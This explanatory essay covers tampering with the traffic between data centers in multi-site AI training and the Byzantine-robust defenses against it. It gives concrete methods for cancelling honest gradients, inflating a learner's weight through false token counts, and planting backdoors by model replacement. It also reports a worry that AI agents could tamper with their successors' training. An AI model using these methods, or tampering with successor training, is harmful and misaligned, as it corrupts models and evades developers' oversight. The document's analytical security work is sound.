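# Tampering with training traffic between data centers, and Byzantine-robust aggregation

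## What do training sites send each other?

Developers of the largest AI models now sometimes train a single model across several data centers. Each site (one data center, or a tightly connected campus) holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The sites keep their copies in agreement by sending each other long lists of numbers over fiber. An attacker who can alter these numbers can degrade the model or teach it hidden behavior, and a faulty chip can also corrupt them. Engineers can defend the exchange by authenticating the messages, by combining them under a rule that tolerates a few bad ones, or by recomputing them and comparing the results. How well these defenses work depends on what the messages contain, how big they are, and what the receiving machine does with them.

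### Gradients and the plain average

A neural network is a very large formula whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Write $d$ for how many there are; in a large language model $d$ runs from billions to trillions. During training, a single number, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next word of some text. The gradient is a vector of $d$ entries, one per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. In one training step the machines compute the gradient $g$ on a batch of text and move all the weights $\theta$ a short way against it:

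$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number. Real runs use a more elaborate optimizer, usually AdamW, which rescales each entry using a running record of earlier gradients.

Data-parallel training splits the batch. Each of $n$ workers starts from the same weights, computes a gradient $g_i$ on its own part of the batch, and all of them then apply the average:

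$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

If the parts are equal in size, this average matches the gradient that a single machine would have computed on the whole batch, apart from rounding, so splitting the work does not reduce quality. However, the copies have to wait for one another. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the public internet, describes training as a sequence of global barriers, where at each step the copies exchange gradients and apply the same update so that they stay identical.

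Averaging doesn't limit how much any one input can change the result. Suppose four workers send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for some parameter. The average is 1.0. If one of the 1.0s arrives as −9, the average becomes −1.5, and every copy of the model moves that parameter in the wrong direction.

### Why runs now span several sites

The main reason to split training across sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* projected training clusters of 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can supply. The most spare capacity it could find at any one US gas plant was about 800 megawatts, and grid operators take over 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. Chips are also scattered, because new generations reach different sites at different times and idle chips stay where they were installed.

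Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. They expect grid constraints to push training of the next models into separate regions, possibly more than 200 kilometers apart. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in Ohio, which already joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings. Those buildings share a campus, so they still count as one site. By November 2026, Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on networks to join clusters across regions, according to Shilov (2026) in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

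Several runs have already crossed between data centers:

- Google trained Gemini Ultra on pods of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers, with data parallelism between the pods, as its engineers wrote in *Gemini* (2023). They used the same arrangement with 8,960-chip pods for *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, put that run's goodput, the rate of useful progress relative to undisturbed running, at 93 percent. Epoch AI describes the buildings as near one another.
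- In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half of them in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. A message took 21 milliseconds to go there and back. Throughput stayed above 96 percent of what the same number of GPUs achieved at one site.
- In 2026 Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), as Douillard reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026).
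- Academics have tried it on a small scale. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) covers a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained across three public supercomputers, LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands, which share neither a network nor a file system.

Epoch AI thinks companies will fill single large campuses first and split a training run across sites only when they can't get enough power any other way. If so, the typical multi-site run will have a handful of sites under one owner, rather than the thousands of strangers' devices considered in much of the research on faulty updates.

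### The all-reduce: exchanging gradients at every step

In the Gemini and NVIDIA runs, sites exchanged gradients at every training step. This exchange relies on all-reduce, an operation that adds up vectors held by many machines and gives each machine the total. Sending everything to one machine would overload its network links, so engineers often arrange the machines in a ring.

In a ring of four sites, A, B, C and D, each site sends only to the next, and D sends to A. Each site cuts its gradient into four blocks. A sends its block 1 to B. B adds its own block 1 and sends the sum to C. C adds its own and sends A+B+C to D, which adds the last term and holds the total. Blocks 2, 3 and 4 go round in the same way at the same time, from different starting points, so no link is idle. After three passes each site holds the total for one block, and three more passes carry the totals to every site.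 With $n$ sites, each one sends $2(n-1)/n$ times the size of the gradient, which is 1 times its size for two sites and 1.75 times for eight.

After the first hop, then, what travels is partial sums. C never receives B's block 1 by itself, only A+B. If something corrupts the message from A to B, the error enters the total and all four sites end up with the same wrong number, and nothing in the later traffic indicates where it came in. If the corruption happens while the finished totals are circulating, some sites get the right number and others the wrong one, and the copies start to differ. This also makes trouble for any robust rule that has to see each worker's update separately. (With only two sites the sum hides nothing, since each can subtract its own gradient from the total.)

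When training spans data centers, the ring is only one layer of the exchange. NVIDIA's version has three stages. First, the GPUs inside each data center sum their gradients, leaving each GPU with one slice of the site's total. GPUs with matching slices then sum them across the long-distance link. Finally, the GPUs in each data center share the results among themselves. Each number sent across the link is therefore already a sum over every GPU at the site. Li and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the traffic in Meta's 100,000-GPU deployment crossed between buildings.

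Training systems commonly send each entry of the gradient as a 16-bit number, or 2 bytes. A gradient for 12 billion parameters is therefore 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabits, which takes about 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps and 96 seconds at 2 Gbps. If computing a step takes five seconds and doesn't overlap with the transfer, the chips are idle almost nine-tenths of the time at 5 Gbps. For a trillion parameters, the gradient is 2 terabytes, and sending it at the same speed takes 53 minutes per step.

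One option is to buy much larger links. Epoch AI considered a 72-trillion-parameter model trained at 23 sites, with 6 million Gbps between neighboring sites. It estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The other option is for sites to exchange data less often.

### DiLoCo: exchanging the result of many steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, took the second way. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and the method has two loops. In the inner loop each site starts from the shared weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$ and trains alone for $H$ steps with AdamW, typically 500 of them, ending at weights $\theta_i^{(t)}$ of its own. It then computes an outer gradient, the difference between where it started and where it finished, and the sites average these:

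$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i^{(t)}$$

Some papers, including *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026), call the same quantity a pseudo-gradient. The new weights are subtracted from the old ones so that the result can be used as a gradient. Stepping against it moves the shared weights toward the sites' new weights.

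The outer loop takes that step. Subtracting $\Delta^{(t)}$ as it is would simply average the sites' weights, and Douillard and colleagues got poor results from plain outer steps of this kind. They got the best ones from Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying memory $m$ of earlier rounds. In the notation of *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025):

$$m^{(t)} = \beta\, m^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \beta\, m^{(t)}\right)$$

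Here $\alpha$ is the outer learning rate and $\beta$, often 0.9, sets how slowly the memory fades. The memory holds on to errors as well. Suppose an error $e$ gets into the averaged outer gradient in one round and every later round is clean. It shifts the weights by $\alpha(1+\beta)e$ at once, then by $\alpha\beta^2 e$, $\alpha\beta^3 e$ and so on, which adds up to $\alpha e/(1-\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.9$ that is ten times $\alpha e$, and less than a fifth of it arrives in the round where the error happened. (This leaves out whatever the later inner training does to correct it.)

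In the main experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model for 64,000 steps and exchanged updates 128 times. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same computation and an exchange at every step. Increasing the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9 percent worse. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out that each exchange is as large as in ordinary data-parallel training, since an outer gradient has $d$ entries just like a gradient. But there are far fewer exchanges, and each carries hundreds of steps of a site's work.

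### Decoupled DiLoCo: learners and a syncer

In the original DiLoCo the sites still wait for one another at each exchange, so one broken site stalls the rest. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a paper from Google that appeared in April 2026, removed the waiting. $M$ learners, each a self-contained training job on its own group of chips, deal with a central component called the syncer, which keeps the reference copy of the weights and the outer momentum. The team also cut the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size and staggered them, so that one fragment is due for merging at each step and every fragment comes round once in 24 steps. A cycle for one fragment goes like this:

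1. Each learner trains on its own data without pausing. After every step it sends the syncer a short status message with its step count and, for each fragment, how many steps and tokens (word pieces) it has processed since that fragment last came back.
2. When the fragment falls due, the syncer waits until at least $K$ of the $M$ learners have reported. This is the minimum quorum.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that slower learners can join. This is the grace window.
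4. The syncer pulls the fragment from every learner that reported, subtracts each version from its own stored one to get the outer gradients, and merges them, giving each learner an influence that depends on the counts it reported.
5. It applies the outer optimizer with Nesterov momentum and sends the new fragment to all the learners.
6. Each learner overwrites its local weights for that fragment with what it received, and carries on.

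The grace window adds no training time, because learners keep computing during an exchange, which may take up to two steps. The slack is the length of two steps minus the time spent reaching the quorum and synchronizing, and the window may use only part of it. The team normally set $K = 1$, which allows a single learner to supply the whole update in a round. In a test with eight learners on two generations of chips, the average text score at that setting was 51.4 without a grace window and 55.3 with one, compared with 54.4 when the syncer waited for all eight learners.

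For most of the model, the team does the merge in step 4 by averaging the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately, then multiplying the two. Outer gradients from different learners are nearly perpendicular, so a plain average of $M$ of them would shrink the result by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$. The team still uses a plain average for the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Where the lengths and directions are averaged separately, one oversized vector can no longer dominate the direction, but it can still inflate the length without limit.

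Step 6 matters for tampering because the syncer sends back finished weights, and in the published algorithm a learner never compares them with its own before installing them. The team tried blending the old and new weights, but found that complete replacement worked best with many learners. Calling the syncer "central" is a little misleading, because it runs on ordinary processors in $M$ shards, one for each learner, and the shards merge a fragment by an all-reduce among themselves.

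For the 12-billion-parameter run, the team placed eight learners in four parts of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. A run can therefore have more workers than regions. Douillard reports that it was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization. By the paper's own account, this comparison is somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, as a company would for a serious one. Douillard's other headline comparison, 0.84 Gbps against 198 Gbps, comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, with one-second steps and outer gradients compressed to 4 bits per entry.

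A healthy learner also sends its weights and optimizer state to a peer that is new or has been away too long. Together these are about three times the size of the model. The table gives the size of a single copy at 2 bytes per entry and the time to send it over a 5 Gbps link.

| Message | How often | 12 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Every step | 24 GB, 38 seconds | 2 TB, 53 minutes |
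| DiLoCo outer gradient | About every 500 steps | 24 GB, 38 seconds | 2 TB, 53 minutes |
| Decoupled DiLoCo fragment | Every step | 1 GB, 1.6 seconds | 83 GB, 2.2 minutes |
| Recovery copy | When a learner joins or returns | 72 GB, 1.9 minutes | 6 TB, 2.7 hours |

### Byzantine faults

A quorum copes with learners that go silent, but not with learners that keep sending updates with wrong numbers. Computer scientists call this second kind of failure a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. They proved a result about generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them may tell different generals different things. With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only when more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal, so three generals cannot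 cope with even one traitor. With signatures that nobody can forge, agreement is possible however many traitors there are. In distributed training, a Byzantine worker is one whose messages may be arbitrarily wrong, whether through malice or a broken chip, and $f$ is the number of Byzantine workers a defense assumes among the $n$ workers. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested its system by simulating more than a million chips that failed at random, but the simulated chips only stopped or slowed down and never sent wrong updates.

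## Who could alter this traffic, and from where?

An attacker chooses the errors in an update deliberately, whereas a broken chip introduces them by accident. What an attacker can do depends on whether they control the fiber between sites, the network equipment, a server at one site, the syncer, or the store that holds the secret keys.

Cryptography helps a lot in some of these places and hardly at all in others. Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key. A message authentication code, or authentication tag, is a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. If every message also carries a number that never repeats, the receiver can reject old copies. With hop-by-hop authentication, each network device along the path checks the tag and makes a new one for the next stretch.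 With end-to-end authentication, the sending machine makes the tag and only the machine that uses the message checks it.

In the table, "everything" means reading, dropping, delaying, replaying, changing and forging messages. The last two columns assume that engineers encrypt, number and tag the messages, and that each site has its own keys.

| Attacker's position | No cryptography | Hop-by-hop | End-to-end |
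|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber between sites | Everything | Drop, delay | Drop, delay |
| Switch or router | Everything | Everything | Drop, delay |
| Network card | Everything | Everything | Drop, delay; everything if the card makes the tags or can write to the server's memory |
| Server at one site | Everything with its own traffic; forge other sites' messages | Same | Everything with its own traffic |
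| Syncer | Everything, for all sites | Same | Same |
| Key store, with no access to the path | Nothing | Nothing until the attacker also reaches the path, then everything | Same |

### On the path between sites

Long fiber links leave the owner's property and run through ducts and equipment huts that a carrier may control. An attacker who diverts a little of the light can read the traffic. Altering it is harder because the attacker has to insert equipment that receives the signal, changes it and sends it on without falling behind. This is much easier on the 2 to 5 Gbps links of Google's 12-billion-parameter run than on the enormous links Epoch AI priced for exchanging gradients at every step. Ordinary network checksums don't prevent tampering, because anyone can recompute one after changing a message.

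An eavesdropper can learn more from some training designs than from others. Gradients show only how the model is changing. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners send the weights themselves, one fragment at a time, so someone who records the link for 24 steps has a nearly current copy of the whole model. Recording a recovery copy also gives them the optimizer state. Encryption hides the contents of this traffic, but the size and timing of the bursts still show when the sites exchange updates.

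Hop-by-hop protection does nothing against an attacker inside a switch or router, since the device decrypts each message and can change it before making the next tag. With end-to-end protection, that attacker can only drop or delay messages. But the device still has to read addresses, so the attacker can target only one site's messages. Break-ins of this kind can be hard to investigate. Eclypsium, a company that sells security monitoring for hardware and firmware, quotes the incident-response firm Mandiant as saying that its investigators had to invent new methods to get evidence out of proprietary network devices.

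A modern network card can be a small computer, known as a data processing unit (DPU). Some cards encrypt and tag the traffic so that the main processor doesn't have to. An attacker who controls such a card can see the update before it is encrypted and change it before the card makes the tag. Some cards can also write directly into the server's memory, which gives the attacker much the same powers as controlling the server.

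### On a server at one site

An update sits in memory as plain numbers before a server tags it. If an attacker changes the numbers there, the site's own software tags the false update and every receiver accepts it. In a ring all-reduce, the attacker can also alter the partial sums that arrive from other sites. Each site adds its own numbers to those sums before passing them on, so the next site would receive changed sums even without an attack.

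In October 2026, Eclypsium published a test of this position in which researchers remotely altered the weights of a running model. NVIDIA partnered on the test, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations. One raised the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the other led the model to advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack can take less than a minute, and users see no sign of it.

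Such tampering works because operators verify a model when they load it. A component with enough privileges can change the weights in memory after those checks, according to Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The company also warns of subtler changes, which might lead a coding model to choose unsafe dependencies or weaken the checks on security certificates, as Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*.

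Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, says the attacker first needs access to the DPU or to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to run a server remotely, and that the relevant protections must be switched off. 何 reports NVIDIA's reply that strong memory-access protections block this path. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and thought them credible, but Eclypsium sells a product for this problem, and its test is better evidence of what an attacker can do after breaking in than of how hard it is to break in. On how an attacker might break in, Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* points to vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's DGX servers and warns that an attacker could use them remotely to put a lasting backdoor in the BMC and so control the models and training data on the server.

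The Eclypsium model was answering questions, not training. During training, a change to the weights at one site can spread. Suppose an attacker adds a vector $e$ to one site's weights during the inner loop of DiLoCo, and local training doesn't undo it. The site's outer gradient then contains $-e$. After averaging over $n$ sites and one plain outer step, every site's weights have moved by

$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\,e$$

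and momentum adds more in later rounds. The site has sent the attacker's change to everyone, with a valid tag. If the sites exchange gradients at every step instead, the edit itself stays at the one site. It distorts the gradients computed there, and engineers can find it by comparing the copies of the weights.

### At the syncer or the key store

To shift the average of $n$ sites' inputs by a vector $s$, an attacker at one site must add $ns$ to that site's input, which is five times the intended shift when there are five sites. An attacker who controls the syncer can add $s$ directly to the average, ignore the honest learners, or send different weights to different learners, which install them without checking. Robust aggregation can't prevent this because the syncer would run the aggregation rule. An attacker who controls a single syncer shard has somewhat less power and can alter what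 that shard adds to the all-reduce, or the weights it returns to its own learner.

The key store is the service that keeps the secret keys and gives them to machines. Stealing keys does not give an attacker access to the network path, but one who also controls a stretch of fiber can do everything that cryptography had prevented, including forging tags that are indistinguishable from real ones. If all the sites share one key, a break-in at any server exposes it, and the attacker can then forge messages from every other site. An attacker who can write to the key store as well as read it might also enroll their own machine as a learner.

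### What the attacker wants and has to know

Stopping a run takes the least knowledge. An attacker can cut a cable, or put a "not a number" value (the code computers use for results such as zero divided by zero) into a gradient. Any sum that includes this value is also "not a number", so an all-reduce spreads it to every site. The operators would notice almost at once and go back to a saved checkpoint, so the attacker would have to strike again to cause another delay. In Decoupled DiLoCo, even cutting off a whole site may not stop the run, since the syncer can carry on with a single learner.

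To worsen the model quietly, an attacker needs to know the number format, roughly which bytes belong to which parameters, how much honest updates vary, how the syncer combines them and what the operators monitor. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this "model sabotage" and think it relatively easy to detect. Developers save checkpoints and record the loss at each one, so random noise in the weights shows up as a sudden jump in loss, and benchmarks reveal lost abilities. This is convincing for crude changes, but I'm less sure it holds for a small, steady loss of quality, because a developer training its largest model yet has no clean copy to compare it with and can only use a forecast from smaller runs.

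Planting specific behavior, which Banerjee and Aarne call model subversion, demands the most of an attacker. The behavior can range from a general political bias to backdoors (hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger) to what they call secret loyalties, where a model works for the attacker in all kinds of situations without a trigger. To compute an update that teaches such behavior, an attacker needs the architecture, a recent copy of the weights, suitable training examples and enough chips to run the model. They also have to judge how far the other sites will dilute the update and whether later training will erase it. An attacker can get the weights from unencrypted traffic, so encryption makes this goal harder even for someone who finds another way to insert messages.

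Poisoning the training data may be easier than altering updates. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the main route, because outsiders can do it by publishing text. They cite Anthropic researchers who planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with just 250 documents. But an outsider can't be sure that the poisoned text will get past the developer's filters or have the intended effect, whereas someone who alters updates bypasses the filters. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend signing checkpoints to stop an attacker from replacing a finished model with another, but a signature made after a bad update has entered the weights would certify the tampered model.

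### fast16: a precedent from 2005

The closest real precedent is fast16, malware that silently changed the results of engineering simulations. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (April 2026) dates the malware's main components to the summer of 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. One component spread across a local network by copying itself to machines with weak administrator passwords. It did not install itself where it found certain security products. The other component, a driver, used 101 rules to find and rewrite particular instructions in memory as Windows read programs from disk. One block of arithmetic it inserted altered the program's results.

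Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) describes how that block worked. It waited until one quantity in the simulation had reached five times a starting value and recorded the highest value of another. It used that peak to calculate a false response curve, which it then kept fixed. The curve left small inputs unchanged, put middle-range inputs on a sloping line, and replaced large ones with a constant. Reversemode could not tell what physical process the attackers had in mind.

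Symantec's *Fast16* later supplied an answer. Its researchers confirmed that the malware targeted two simulation programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, and acted on simulations of high explosives. Much of the tampering began only when the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion weapon. In LS-DYNA the malware then reduced the reported stresses along a slope chosen to reach 1 percent of their true values at a density of 60. If the slope is a straight line, the fraction of the true value left at density $\rho$ is

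$$m(\rho) = 1 - 0.99 \times \frac{\rho - 30}{30}$$

At a density of 33, that is about 90 percent, which is a modest error. When Symantec ran a simulation to that density, the material compressed too much. In AUTODYN, the slopes ended between 8 and 42 percent, depending on the software version.

Nobody knows whether the victims noticed. Symantec points out that changing only some outputs makes them inconsistent with others, which an expert might spot. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the software, and the group for one older build seems to have been added after the group for a newer one. Perhaps the users had gone back to the older build because the newer one was giving strange results, and the attackers then added rules for it.

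*Fast16 Malware* (Schneier, 2026) describes fast16 as almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and as having been used against Iran. Part of the evidence is a list, leaked in 2017, of US National Security Agency instructions to its hackers on how to treat other tools they might come across. The instruction for fast16 was to carry on as if there were nothing to see, which fits a tool made by the United States or by an ally.

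Like fast16, an attack on gradients would change numbers inside a long calculation while the software appeared to work normally. People could expose either attack by comparing results. SentinelLABS notes that checking a calculation on a separate system would have exposed fast16, and thinks the malware spread through a facility partly so that every machine would give the same wrong answer. In training, the all-reduce itself would give every site the same corrupted total.

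Unlike an attack on training traffic, fast16 ran on the computer doing the calculation, so protecting the network links would not have stopped the false results. It altered calculations of known physics, where an expert can often tell what the answer should look like. Nobody knows in advance what a gradient should be, because it changes with every batch of text. But later gradients respond to the damaged weights and may push them back, whereas an engineer might use fast16's false result as it stood. An attacker on a training run therefore has to repeat the change, or choose one that later training won't undo. They would also have to keep up with changes to the developer's software, as fast16's creators apparently did for years.

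### Who would want to do this?

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, since they have the money, the skills and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, and an insider may already have access to a server, the syncer or the keys. They also worry that AI agents could tamper with the training of their successors. They think ordinary criminals are unlikely to attack, since criminals can earn more from ransomware or stolen data.

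The best-known argument that states would sabotage AI training comes from a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI). The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarizes it, a state that builds and controls superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security, and one that loses control of it could endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to interfere in either case. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They expect states to begin by spying, then covertly degrade rivals' training runs, and then attack openly, according to Maginative's *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best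 Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), restates the central claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

This argument about incentives makes some kinds of tampering more plausible than others. Quiet damage to a model is a poor deterrent, because it works only while nobody finds it, and a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Covert degradation could still delay a rival, which may be all a state wants. Backdoors need a different motive, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest some, such as making a coding model slip vulnerabilities into American software or making a military drone fail to engage targets that carry a certain mark.

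States can also slow a rival down without learning anything about its training software. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that China, which makes most of the world's generators and transformers for data centers, could delay the parts needed for repairs after an attack. Banerjee and Aarne thought sabotage by states unlikely for now, because AI was not yet essential to weapons development and they saw no urgent race between the United States and China. They expected it to become more likely as AI became central to weapons. They also noted that a state caught attacking American companies risks retaliation. Secrecy lowers that risk, and fast16 stayed secret for a long time. Someone uploaded its main file to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, almost ten years before SentinelLABS described it, and hardly any of the scanners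 there flagged it.

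## What can an attacker achieve by changing updates?

If nobody authenticates the messages and the sites take a plain average, an attacker who controls one update controls the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for any number of workers. Suppose $n-1$ honest workers send gradients $g_1, \dots, g_{n-1}$ and the attacker wants the average to equal some vector $U$. The attacker sends

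$$g_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i$$

The honest terms cancel, so the average is exactly $U$. The same method works for any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight isn't zero. Operators could set that weight to zero, but they would first have to find out which worker to exclude.

To hit $U$ exactly, the attacker has to know the sum of the honest gradients, but a rough guess is often enough. Gradients computed on large batches of similar text resemble one another, so suppose they all equal $g$. An attacker who sends $-(n-1)g$ brings the average to zero and stops the training. One who sends $-(2n-1)g$ reverses it, so that each step makes the model worse. With 100 workers, these updates are 99 and 199 times the normal length. With four sites they are 3 and 7 times the normal length, and with two sites an update of perfectly normal length, pointing the wrong way, is enough to stop the training.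 (Outer gradients from different sites are nearly perpendicular, so in DiLoCo an attacker would have to read the other sites' messages in order to cancel them.)

### What clipping, Adam and the loss curve catch

Training code rarely uses the average exactly as it arrives. Most of it first clips the gradient, which means shortening it to a maximum length $c$ if it is longer:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

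Clipping the gradient to a maximum length $c$ stops a very large gradient from moving the weights too far in one step. But if the clipping comes after the averaging, the attacker can still choose the direction of the step. Suppose three sites send the same gradient of length 1, the fourth sends one of length 1,000 at right angles to it, and $c$ is 1. The average has a length of about 250, so clipping divides everything by 250. The honest sites' part shrinks from 0.75 to 0.003, and the model takes a full-length step in the attacker's direction. Clipping each site's gradient before averaging works better because it limits the attacker's contribution to $c/n$ per round, where $n$ is the number of sites.

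The optimizer gives some protection too. Adam and its variant AdamW keep two running averages for each parameter, $m$ of the gradient and $v$ of its square, and use the first divided by the root of the second:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a single huge gradient value $G$ for some parameter makes $m$ about $0.1G$ and $\sqrt{v}$ about $0.22G$. The parameter therefore moves by less than half the learning rate on that step and by about six times the learning rate in total, however large $G$ is. But if $G$ was 1,000 times the normal size, $v$ takes about 200 steps to return close to normal, and for most of that time honest gradients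 hardly move the parameter.

In DiLoCo, Adam doesn't help against altered messages because it runs inside each site, before the site computes its outer gradient. The outer step uses Nesterov momentum, which doesn't rescale individual entries, so an altered outer gradient reaches the shared weights at full size.

Even when Adam acts on the average, it can't protect a run from malicious gradients added at every step. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Their attacker knew the current weights and had similar data, but could not see the honest gradients. When malicious gradients made up 1 percent of the total at each step, accuracy fell to about 10 percent, the same as guessing, with both plain gradient descent and Adam. Without an attack,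 Adam reached 67 percent. One attack reversed the average gradient, and another that turned it at right angles to the honest one was just as destructive.

Attacks like these are easy to notice. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) multiplied some of their malicious gradients by 1,000 and remarked that in practice the length alone would reveal them. They also pretrained ALBERT-large, a small language model by current standards, on 16 machines, 7 of which began attacking partway through. Some attacks raised the loss considerably even with the defense running. Once the defense had expelled the attackers, the loss recovered much faster than a fresh run would have reached the same level. Crude damage therefore mostly wastes the operators' time. A backdoor is harder to notice because it needn't change the loss on ordinary text.

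### Three places to make the change

If an attacker adds a vector $e$ to the update from one of $n$ sites, the average shifts by $e/n$. If the receiving machine gets each site's update separately, operators can examine each one and trace a bad update to its site.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, an attacker at one learner has another way to gain influence. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the syncer weights each learner by

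$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

and takes both counts from the learner's own status messages. A learner that reports ten times as many tokens as it processed, with the true number of steps, gets 100 times the weight. Among four otherwise equal learners, that is 97 percent of the total, and the update itself can be of normal length. The published algorithm doesn't check these counts, although engineers could easily add a limit, since they know how many tokens a step contains.

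In a ring all-reduce, the attacker can add $e$ to a partial sum instead. The average again shifts by $e/n$, but operators can no longer trace the change to a site, because every site's own gradient was correct. Near the end of a block's trip around the ring, the partial sum also includes nearly all the honest gradients, which the attacker needs to apply Blanchard and colleagues' formula.

Gorbunov and colleagues treat this as an attack on the aggregation, separate from attacks on the gradient, and it is partly why they chose a butterfly all-reduce instead of a ring. In a butterfly all-reduce, each machine collects one part of the gradient from all the others, combines the versions and sends back the result. This takes no more traffic than a ring. Only one machine combines each part, and it receives everyone's contribution unmixed, so a wrong result for a part points to the machine that combined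 it.

The attacker can also change the weights that the syncer sends back after the merge. In Decoupled DiLoCo the learners install these weights unchecked, so the full change $e$ enters the model without being divided by $n$. The change also reaches the syncer's reference copy at the next merge. If the attacker changed only one learner's copy, a plain outer step moves the reference weights by $\alpha e/n$, where $\alpha$ is the outer learning rate. If the attacker changed every learner's copy in the same way, every outer gradient contains $-e$ and the reference weights move by the full $\alpha e$. A robust aggregation rule wouldn't help in that case, because it limits inputs that disagree with the majority, and all the inputs contain the same change.

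The earlier design in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) limits this a little. Each site receives an averaged outer gradient, takes the outer step itself and blends the result with its local weights. If the blend is half and half, only half of a change to the new weights enters the site's weights immediately.

### Model replacement

The standard way to plant a backdoor through an average comes from research on federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, named it model replacement. The attacker takes the shared weights $\theta$ and trains them on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples until they have a model $X$ that does both jobs well. If they submitted $X$ as it is, averaging would dilute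 the backdoor, so they submit

$$\theta_a = \theta + \gamma\,(X - \theta), \qquad \gamma = n$$

The server averages the changes from all $n$ participants. The factor $\gamma$ cancels the division by $n$, so the new shared model is $X$ plus the honest participants' contributions. Late in training, those contributions largely cancel out, and the new model is close to $X$.

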